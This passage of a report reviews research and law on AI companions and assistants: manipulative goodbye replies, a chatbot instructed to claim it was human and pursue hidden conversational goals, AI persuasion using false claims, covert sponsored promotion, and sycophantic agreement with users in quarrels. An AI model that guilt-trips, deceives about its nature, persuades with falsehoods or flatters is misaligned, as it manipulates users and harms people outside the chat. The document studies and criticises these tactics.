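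Guilt didn't explain any of the delay either. This is surprising for a message like "I exist solely for you", but De Freitas and colleagues hadn't expected much guilt after a single short chat. The finding is therefore compatible with people feeling guilty when a long-term companion acts hurt or insecure. The researchers measured these emotions but didn't vary them separately, so the explanation is less certain than the finding that the replies delay people.

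Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether conversation length matters. Participants talked to the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes and then got either a neutral reply or "one more thing". The tactic worked equally well after both lengths, so it doesn't need a relationship to work. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. A relationship might still strengthen this tactic, or those that rely on guilt, but the experiment couldn't test that because 15 minutes is too short to form much of a relationship.

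Suspicion may give people some defence against this tactic. According to the HBS AI Institute, the research also found that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in the chat when they suspect manipulation.

### What it costs the company

People who read about the invented app were much more likely to say they would quit after the arm-grabbing reply or "I exist solely for you". They were also more likely to say they would warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. "One more thing" did not detectably increase any of these reactions, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. "You're leaving already?" only made them somewhat more likely to hold the company liable.

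A company that tracked its cancellations would therefore have reason to drop the crude tactics and keep the one that holds people longest. This is the paper's most worrying result, because customers' complaints would not remove the most effective tactic. But it rests on what people said they would do about a fictional company. The neutral reply in this experiment was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the milder tactics seem friendly by comparison.

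The apps don't look finely tuned. "One more thing" was the fourth most common tactic, but it should have been the most common if companies had optimised their replies for engagement and got the same results as the researchers.

### A chatbot with a hidden plan

An assistant can manipulate someone with a single goodbye message, but it can also steer a whole relationship. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 people, mostly in their twenties, talk to a chatbot called Day for about a month. Before each chat, a language model read everything the person had written and wrote a profile of them, a list of memories, and goals for the conversation. A different model used these to write Day's replies.

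Day had two strategies. With one, it kept asking about a subject even when the person tried to deflect. With the other, it acted bored and changed the subject. The researchers switched strategies on fixed dates, so 18 of the participants experienced both without knowing it. Day also had instructions to present itself as human. When someone asked how an AI could eat pizza, it answered, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day". The participants had already agreed to talk to a chatbot that imitates people, so the claim probably fooled few of them.

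People felt that Day was steering them but didn't see the plan behind it. One said that Day "railroaded the conversation", and another said it had a mind of its own. Some pushed back, including a woman who answered Day's questions with her own "so that he would work for me, not me for him". Others gave way. One man stopped teasing Day because he felt he was being mean to someone.

The researchers then revealed the plan in stages during an interview. Participants first reread their own chats and marked whatever struck them. Next they saw extracts from other people's chats, which often made them wonder whether replies that had felt personal were part of a pattern. Finally, they saw the profile, memories and goals that Day had used with them.

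This gave some participants a greater sense of control but spoiled the experience for others, who could now see the companion's strategies. Afterwards, 12 of the 22 wanted to set limits themselves, for example by telling Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". Yun and colleagues recommend that companions explain their strategies only when users ask, so that people who enjoy the illusion can keep it.

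That is a sensible compromise for a companion with benign goals, but a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask. People also saw Day's goals only after the chats, so it is unknown whether they would have resisted those goals had they seen them at the start. By Klenk's test, the persistent strategy is more doubtful, because people often change the subject when they want someone to stop, and Day was instructed to carry on.

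### Persuasion by a stranger

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models can change people's minds, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and then rated their agreement again.

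The AI models moved people's views by about 14 points more than a chat about something neutral did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved views by 8 points, professional canvassers by 7 and ordinary people by 5. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. They later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but were still 4 points behind it.

The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as theirs. Normally it wrote 294 words at a time, compared with their 54, and replied almost instantly. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much information it can supply.

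In another test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21p and professional canvassers raised it by 7p.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought it had made things up (r = 0.05). Giving people facts is usually the opposite of manipulating them, but a system that makes whatever claims will persuade, true or not, would fail Klenk's test while appearing to teach patiently.

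When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on donations. One conversation with an AI system is therefore unlikely to change someone's politics permanently. But someone with an AI companion may have hundreds of conversations, and the researchers don't know whether repetition would preserve the effect or add to it.

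These persuaders were strangers, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The results therefore don't show how much an existing bond adds to persuasion. It could add a great deal, since a message from a friend can be unusually effective, or little, if persuasion depends mostly on the amount of information provided. A user might even resist a familiar companion better because she knows how it exaggerates.

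To measure the effect of the bond itself, an experiment must vary the relationship but keep the argument the same. Researchers could randomly assign people to use a companion for a month, then give half of them an argument from that companion and the other half the same argument from an unfamiliar chatbot. Any difference between the groups would be due to the relationship. The comparison between 5 and 15 minutes with a companion had roughly this structure, but participants would have needed weeks with the companion instead of minutes.

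### When the assistant has something to sell

A user's bond with an assistant is worth money to the company if it affects what the user does. When De Freitas and colleagues audited the six companion apps, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements, and every app except Flourish sold premium extras.

A company's incentives depend on how its assistant makes money. An app with advertisements can earn more from each extra minute of use. Eighty extra seconds a day is trivial for one user, but across a million users it adds up to about 22,000 hours of attention daily. A subscription company earns nothing directly from that time and loses money when people cancel. This gives it good reason to avoid annoying users, but also a reason to make cancelling feel like abandoning someone. A company that earns money from sales through its assistant has a reason to influence what people buy.

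General-purpose assistants face the same conflict. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) report in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* that major companies are experimenting with sponsored content in AI products, after earlier calling advertising in chats a "last resort". They also cite an estimate that about 23% of US consumers made a purchase with help from AI in December 2025.

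Their own experiments tested the effects of sponsorship on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. Software randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored". Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of these guesses that were right, with a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

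| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, while putting sponsored books first made little difference. The share was about six percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but that difference could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it harder to notice but also much less effective, so a company that hid it would make fewer sales.

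By Klenk's test, this was manipulation by design. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot's promotion of them had nothing to do with what the reader would enjoy. The labelled version is not manipulation by the hidden-influence test but still is by Klenk's, which is a good reason not to treat disclosure as a complete remedy.

The harm in this case was slight. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, readers who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their choice about as often as the others. After learning about the sponsorship, only about 5% more of them gave it up. But the e-book was free, and they had only just started using the chatbot. An assistant with information that a user is lonely every December could time its recommendations for then, and it might recommend something with higher stakes, such as a loan.

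### Is warmth a form of manipulation?

People's fondness for a friendly assistant doesn't by itself make the assistant suspect. Patients often become attached to a kind nurse, and her kindness isn't a trick. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* notes that critics fear manipulation and addiction, while advocates hope for less loneliness and better mental health. De Freitas himself is partly on the advocates' side, since his earlier experiments found that companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard.

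Flourish is the best evidence that an assistant can be warm without being manipulative. It offers emotional support and didn't pressure the simulated user in any of its 200 goodbyes. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so it also had less to gain from pressuring users.

Most companies may make their assistants warm in order to make money, but hotels train receptionists to smile for the same reason, and few guests feel manipulated. The motive matters less than what happens to the warmth when it stops making money. A receptionist who is friendly until guests check out, then sulks, is using friendliness to pressure them. Similarly, a companion that is affectionate until its user mentions cancelling, or spending the evening with a friend, is using her affection for it to control her.

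Attachment makes users easier to hurt, so a company that encourages it should check how its assistant treats them. The assistant can still be warm. In the chat experiment, Jessie's neutral reply was "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day", and people who received it left, on average, 16 seconds later.

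## How does an assistant's influence reach people who do not use it?

People stayed in a chat over a minute longer after Jessie's "one more thing" than after a neutral goodbye. That delay could also have kept a friend waiting. Assistants can affect outsiders in much more serious ways. A user can use an assistant's verdict in a quarrel, an AI system can join a discussion among people who didn't invite it, and a community can lose track of which messages AI helped to write.

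### How often models take the user's side

Someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant usually gives only their own side. The risk to the other person depends partly on how readily the assistant agrees. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested how readily 11 language models agree with users. The test used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

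Another AI model sorted the replies to the advice requests and the harmful statements. The endorsement rate is the share of replies that explicitly approved of the user's conduct, among those that either approved or objected. Human advisers endorsed the conduct in 39% of the advice requests. The paper's abstract reports that models did so 49% more often than humans. This seems to mean percentage points, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. That would put the models at nearly 90%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would put them at only 58%. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful statements.

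These rates include only replies that took a clear side, which the typical model did for just 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining replies in various ways.

In all 2,000 Reddit posts, the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models had to answer with a bare verdict, and on average they cleared the writer in 51% of cases. A model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half. A better test of bias is to give a model each side's account of the same conflict and see whether it clears both people. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a set of tests called ELEPHANT that includes this one. The advice requests are stronger evidence that models favour the user, because people had answered the same requests.

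The percentages are also getting old. In the preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. Their version of GPT-4o was older than the flattering update of April 2025, so that update doesn't explain the result. Two later papers give further reasons for caution. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reuses the measure but adds to the AI judge's instructions, because the judge had misclassified some replies. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes* compares consumer apps with the APIs that developers use, and finds that results from one don't directly carry over to the other. Models may therefore behave differently in the apps where most people ask about their quarrels.

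### Eight rounds about a real quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 US adults to find out how agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined being a Reddit user whom the community had blamed for a conflict, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

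The chatbot was GPT-4o, given one of two sets of instructions. The agreeable version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical version treated them as the opposite. The researchers checked that the agreeable version sided with the user about as often as commercial models did.

Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves, which together measured their willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after agreeable replies than after critical ones. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

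| Agreeable minus critical, in points | Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | Own conflict, eight-round chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
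| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people who got the agreeable version felt about 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship and 13% more likely to say they would use the assistant again. A warm tone made no reliable difference to how people judged the conflict. Neither did labelling the reply as human or AI, although people trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it.

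Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after agreeable ones. This is the study's closest evidence of an effect on anyone other than the participants. One likely reason for the difference is that agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

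The main weakness is that nobody got a neutral reply. The half-point gap in the live chat could mean that flattery made people less willing to apologise, that criticism made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, which is a fair reason not to use them. But a group that only wrote about their conflict, without a chatbot, would have helped to show what caused the gap.

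It is also unclear who was right in the live chats. No community had judged these conflicts, and the critical version blamed its users whatever they had done. Some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat and didn't follow up to see whether anyone reconciled.

### Do people really trust a flatterer?

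*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) seems to contradict the finding about trust. In that study, people's overall ratings of a chatbot's sycophancy were unrelated to how much they trusted it. Those who found it obsequious trusted it slightly less and were less inclined to use it (correlations between −0.18 and −0.27).

The two results are compatible if people dislike flattery when they notice it. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and its agreement influenced their judgement more when they saw it as more objective. This is bad for the other person in the quarrel, because calm agreement is harder to dismiss than obvious flattery and can pass for an impartial opinion.

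### Citing the chatbot in an argument

Some people use an assistant to support their side in a confrontation. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 people in the United States, aged 20 to 25, with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. A 22-year-old man described going into a confrontation after consulting ChatGPT: "ChatGPT agrees, and I feel more confident." He said he then tells the other person that they can ask the chatbot too.

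When a man in a dispute suggests letting a chatbot settle it, the chatbot may not be neutral, because he has already given it his account. If the two people ask it on his phone, it may also draw on his earlier conversations with it. The other person then has to argue with both him and a machine that he considers impartial.

On another occasion, the same man asked a chatbot about an argument and it told him he had been in the wrong, so he apologised. An assistant can therefore also help the person who isn't in the conversation. It can also help someone whose family won't listen. One woman used facts from a chatbot to show her relatives that what she was going through was "legitimate". People who ask for support are sometimes right, so an assistant that agrees with them isn't always flattering them.

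Several participants themselves saw the risk to the absent person. One didn't want the chatbot to make the other person "feel like a villain", and another pointed out that it gets only a "small snapshot" of the situation. A third replaced people's names with "person A" and "person B", which protects their privacy but doesn't correct a one-sided story.

The interviews are good evidence that people cite an assistant's agreement in arguments with each other, but not that this is common. Liu and Ishfaq didn't speak to the people on the other side of these arguments. The mother in Bangladesh who asked ChatGPT how to answer hurtful Facebook messages is a similar case, and nobody interviewed the people who received her replies either.

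### A teammate nobody knew was AI

In a quarrel, the assistant's influence passes through its user, but an AI system that takes part in a group can influence everyone directly. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people worked in groups of three over text chat. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents. Everyone went by Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers didn't tell participants about the AI until the end.

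Each group had ten minutes for one of three tasks: ranking items for survival after a winter plane crash, deciding whom a self-driving car should protect, or inventing a film plot. Participants did the task alone before and after the discussion. Supportive AI agents encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian ones questioned assumptions and disagreed. Both kinds made small mistakes and replied at irregular intervals to seem human.

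Participants identified 31% of their AI teammates as AI, but they also took 28% of their human teammates for AI. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, analysed the judgements of 786 people, apparently from the same experiment, and found that they did no better than chance. People suspected teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, but these were poor clues. A more positive tone, a more varied vocabulary and fewer small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" were better signs of AI. A statistical model using such features picked out the AI in 95% of the groups with two humans and one AI, though it might do worse with AI agents of a different design.

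The next table compares those groups with the all-human ones. Psychological safety is how safe people feel taking risks and speaking up in the group. The units are standard deviations, where 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Compared with three humans | One supportive AI | One contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | no reliable change | −0.67 |
| Quality of discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |
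| Satisfaction with teamwork | no reliable change | no reliable change |
| Individual improvement, survival task | no reliable change | +0.88 |

The contrarian AI made people feel less safe and lowered the quality of the discussion, but people who had worked with it on the survival task improved more than those in all-human groups. It may have made them reconsider their rankings, though the experiment didn't test why they improved. There was no such gain in the other two tasks. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) likewise reports that contrarian AI reduced people's satisfaction and sense of safety without improving creative work.

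These effects held whether or not participants were good at spotting the AI. But the experiment doesn't show that the effects are unique to AI, because no group included a person told to be contrary, who might have caused just as much discomfort. The discussion scores are also based on ratings of the group chats, so some of the supportive AI's benefit may come from its own messages rather than from any change in how people talked.

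### Can an AI member improve a discussion?

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, November 2026) gives stronger evidence of AI participants' influence because it analysed the humans' writing separately. The study assigned 221 students to nine online discussion threads: three with only human members, three that also had generic AI agents, and three that had AI agents with personas based on real Reddit users. The students wrote for six minutes and could return at any time over four days.

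| | Humans only | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Similarity of students' comments | 0.40 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.30–0.31 |

Lower similarity means the students' comments covered a wider range of ideas. This is the more interesting result, since AI agents that answer people will almost by definition leave fewer people without a reply. A student whose only reply came from software may or may not feel that anyone was listening.

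The students' wider range is surprising because AI agents talking among themselves were repetitive. In the researchers' simulations of Reddit discussions, comments had an average similarity of 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, compared with 0.23 for human comments on the same posts. So the students didn't get their variety just by copying the AI. The generic agents often asked questions, and those with personas more often told personal stories. Either could have prompted the students to say something new.

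With only three threads in each condition, one unusually lively thread could account for much of the difference. The researchers also measured the discussion rather than relationships, so the study can't show whether the students felt closer to each other or would have kept talking without the AI.

The students' discussions changed by about the same amount with either kind of agent. But in the experiment with undisclosed AI teammates, the AI's manner determined whether the discussion got better or worse. Whoever writes an AI member's instructions can therefore have considerable power over a group. When Borges wrote Liv's character, he also chose a companion for his friends. The contrarian AI's teammates had even less say, because they didn't know about its persona and so couldn't object to it.

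### When nobody can tell who wrote a message

AI can also change a community without joining it, if members use it to write to each other. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing tool for people who answer posts in online mental health communities. Most of these volunteers are untrained, and many who want to help say nothing because they can't find the right words. PeerPen can draft a whole reply or suggest changes to the volunteer's own draft. The volunteer can accept, edit or reject each suggestion.

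In one study, fifteen people used an AI assistant to answer real posts in a copy of Reddit's interface. The assistant made replying easier and them more confident about offering support. They wanted to decide for themselves what to send, and their sense of authorship depended partly on whether the idea behind the reply was theirs.

But they also expected that if such tools became common, readers might begin to doubt all replies, including those that people had written entirely themselves. Kim, Gong and colleagues call this "authorship spillover".

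A reply from a peer offers advice or comfort, and it also shows that a stranger thought someone's trouble was worth half an hour of their evening. AI can improve the advice while making the reply weaker evidence that anyone spent that time. Suppose AI helped to write 30 of the 100 replies in a community, and readers can't tell which ones. Each reply might be at least as helpful as before. But a reader who knows the proportion sees a 30% chance that AI helped with any given reply, so the people who struggled to find their own words for the other 70 get less credit for their effort.

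The experiment with undisclosed teammates makes this worry more plausible, because participants mistook more than a quarter of the humans for AI even though no one had warned them. In a support community, someone making this mistake could tell a person who has just described her own breakdown that she sounds like a chatbot.

Authorship spillover is still a prediction. The 15 participants imagined how a community would react, and none had to decide whether to believe a reply to their own post. Readers might stop caring who chose the words, just as most people don't mind that a friend picked a printed condolence card. The tool may also bring replies to people who would otherwise have received none, and a reply they slightly doubt could be much better for them than silence.

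To detect the loss of trust, researchers would have to measure how much people trust replies written without AI, before and after the tool arrives, and compare the change with that in a similar community without the tool. Asking readers to rate each reply for helpfulness wouldn't reveal it.

### Satisfied users and unsettled quarrels

An invented example shows how users' satisfaction can hide harm to a group. Suppose 100 pairs of flatmates have quarrelled, and all 200 people separately ask an assistant about their quarrel. Each person then decides whether to apologise, independently of their flatmate. With a balanced version of the assistant, some users are annoyed, but each person has a 50% chance of apologising. A flattering version tells everyone they were right, which lowers that chance to 40%.

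| Invented example | Balanced version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users, out of 200 | 150 | 200 |
| Chance that each person apologises | 50% | 40% |
| Pairs in which nobody apologises, out of 100 | 25 | 36 |

Every user of the flattering version is satisfied, but 11 more pairs are left without an apology than with the balanced version. Now suppose that only one flatmate in each pair uses the flattering version, while the other uses no assistant and still has a 50% chance of apologising. Nobody apologises in 30 pairs, five more than with the balanced version. Each of those five pairs includes a flatmate who never used an assistant but still has to live with the quarrel.

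A company that surveyed only its users would pick the flattering version of the assistant. To see the damage, researchers would need to assign versions to pairs of flatmates rather than to individuals, then ask both flatmates separately, a month later, whether they consider the quarrel settled. The main measure should be the share of pairs in which both say yes. Apologies would be easier to count, but a woman whose flatmate bullies her may be right not to apologise. If she gave an apology she didn't owe, it would settle the quarrel for only one of them, and asking both would reveal this.

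## What do current laws require, and what do they leave out?

Most laws on AI assistants would not help the flatmates, because they don't limit how often an assistant can take its user's side. China's rules come closest to covering the case. Since 15 July 2026, companies there may not cater to users so heavily that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. The EU, California and New York mostly impose narrower duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

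### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some uses of AI outright. One of its bans concerns manipulation. Germany's regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* that its conditions are cumulative, so a case must meet all of them. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they come to this:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
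- The techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore decides something they wouldn't otherwise have decided.
- The result is significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

Suppose a companion app falsely tells a man that it will be deleted unless he buys a €500 upgrade, and he pays for the upgrade with his rent money. That probably meets all four conditions. An app that says "I exist solely for you, remember?" when he tries to log off probably doesn't meet them all, because in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment that reply delayed people by less than half a minute.

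The harm threshold keeps regulators out of ordinary sales talk. It also means an app could manipulate all its users slightly every night without clearly breaking the ban. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages that precede its articles) mentions harm that accumulates over time, so an app that spent a year making a user feel guilty for saying goodbye might be covered. But somebody would have to show that the accumulated harm was serious.

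It is also unclear whether anyone has to intend the manipulation. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, argues that nobody does. The Act covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour as well as those with that objective, which supports this reading, but the word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required. The answer matters a great deal for an assistant that learned from people's ratings to flatter them, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

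A related ban, with the same threshold of significant harm, covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, so a lonely 40-year-old would be covered only if a court accepted that loneliness is a social situation. Someone who is lonely at 80 might be covered because of their age.

### The EU's duty to disclose

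Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by their first interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The EU postponed much of the Act in July, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) explains that this duty kept its original date. The only delay within Article 50 gives companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on what those systems generate.

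The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. An assistant such as Liv that phones a restaurant would also have to say on whose behalf it was calling. According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a line in the terms and conditions or calling the system an "assistant" isn't enough disclosure. The guidelines aren't binding. According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they will apply only once it has formally adopted them in every EU language.

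The Commission excludes from this duty cases in which people receive AI output only through someone else, such as a customer service worker who uses AI to help write replies. If a health worker asked a chatbot about the measles vaccine and told a mother what it said, nobody would have to mention the chatbot to her. A law that made people disclose every such source would be intrusive and nearly impossible to enforce, but the exclusion means the duty does not protect families who get an assistant's advice second-hand.

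### California and New York

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, and New York's law both regulate AI companions but define them differently. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can do all of this. But the law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance, and the Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that makers of general-purpose chatbots may not know whether they are covered. Smart speakers are excluded only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce replies likely to stir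 emotions. If Roschelle had lived in California, her Alexa would probably have been exempt when it just set timers, but it might have come under the law after Amazon's update.

The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to be covered, so a company might avoid the law by removing the unprompted questions. The bill also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which may include ChatGPT even when someone confides in it every night.

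Both states require a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. This is probably the most valuable part of either law, because it protects adults as well as children and companies can't comply just by displaying a label.

The other duties are lighter. In New York, the company must tell users at the start of a conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, but need not do so more than once a day. If the conversation continues, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human. If the company knows a user is a minor, California also requires it to tell them they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexual images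 or encouraging sexual conduct. These protections don't apply if the company doesn't know the user is a minor, so the law gives it little reason to find out.

A 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly describes an earlier version of the state's AI companion bill that would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards, the principle behind slot machines, to keep people talking. That version would also have required regular outside audits. The law that passed includes neither provision.

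### China

China's measures cover services offered to the public in China that both imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the measures probably don't apply to companies operating from abroad.

Work assistants, educational services and question-answering tools are exempt only if they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. A programming tutor could lose its exemption if a 14-year-old talked to it every night about his parents' separation. Under New York's law, the company's marketing would matter more than how the boy used the tutor.

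The duties go well beyond disclosure. According to the full text in Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), companies must follow these rules among others:

- They may not make it a goal of the service to replace people's social lives, control their minds or make them dependent.
- When a user asks to leave, they must stop promptly and may not obstruct this by carrying on the conversation.
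- They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and conspicuously remind anyone who seems dependent that the replies come from AI.
- They may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14.
- If a user's life is in danger or they face a serious financial loss, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.
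- They must let users copy and delete their chats, and need separate consent to train models on sensitive details from them.

Companies must also assess a service's safety before launching it, after new technology changes it substantially, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that the assessment exists.

The measures are the most ambitious of these laws, but the Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that they define key concepts too vaguely, don't make it clear enough which companies are responsible, and use too crude a test of who is vulnerable. Dong and Wang would also take people's mental condition into account. That could protect a depressed 30-year-old whom rules about children and the elderly would miss, but the company would first have to learn that he was depressed.

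### Three cases under four sets of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to three situations from earlier sections, assuming that the assistant falls within each law's definition, everyone involved is an adult and nobody is in danger.

| Case | EU | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion makes its user feel guilty for saying goodbye | Depends on whether significant harm is likely | Not caught | Not caught | Caught, if "goodbye" counts as asking to leave |
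| Someone adds an assistant to a group chat without everyone's consent | Not caught, but people it talks to must know it is AI | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught, but members may be able to have their messages deleted |
| A company changes a companion's personality overnight | Not caught | Not caught | Not caught | Depends: a major change requires a safety assessment, but not notice to users |

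In New York, an app could remind a user that it isn't human and then beg him to stay in the next message without breaking the law. China's rules recognise typing a keyword as a way to ask to leave, so answering "goodbye" with a plea to stay, or with "I want to say one more thing", would seem to violate them. Users' complaints probably wouldn't put an end to the second kind of reply.

None of these laws requires a group's consent before someone adds an assistant. They regulate what a company owes the people who interact with its product, and barely cover what friends owe each other. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. If Borges lived in the EU, he might still have duties under the Act because he built Liv himself, and someone who develops a system and puts it into service under his own name can count as its provider. But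 his duty would be to make sure his friends knew Liv was AI, which they did. The EU's data protection law might offer only limited help to the woman who posted the baby photo, because it also exempts purely personal and household activity, though not the companies that process the data.

These laws deal worst with changes to a companion's personality. The EU's duty to disclose that a companion is AI doesn't help users when its personality turns cold overnight. China requires companies to give advance notice, where possible, when they stop providing a service. That might have helped Soulmate's users, but probably not GPT-4o's, since ChatGPT continued with another model. China's measures also don't set a minimum notice period.

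Other laws could apply to all three cases. If a company had promised that a companion would never change, for example, its users might have a claim under contract or consumer law.

### Who can enforce the rules

| Law | Who can enforce it | Largest penalty in money |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU disclosure duty | Mainly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
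| California | Anyone injured by a violation | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | The state's attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| China | The internet regulator and other government departments | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

For large companies, the EU limit is the higher of the two amounts. The EU's AI Office supervises the disclosure duty when one company makes both the general-purpose model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. China's fines are trivial for a company the size of ByteDance, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service. California lets any injured "person" sue, not just a user, so a parent could bring a case. The parent would have to show an injury and a breach of one of the law's specific duties, and making someone feel guilty isn't a breach.

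The best-known actions against AI companion companies have relied on older, more general laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker, Luka, €5 million. It found that Luka had processed users' data without a proper legal basis, hadn't adequately informed them about it, and had no effective way to check their ages. These are ordinary breaches of privacy law, so the authority didn't have to decide whether Replika made people dependent.

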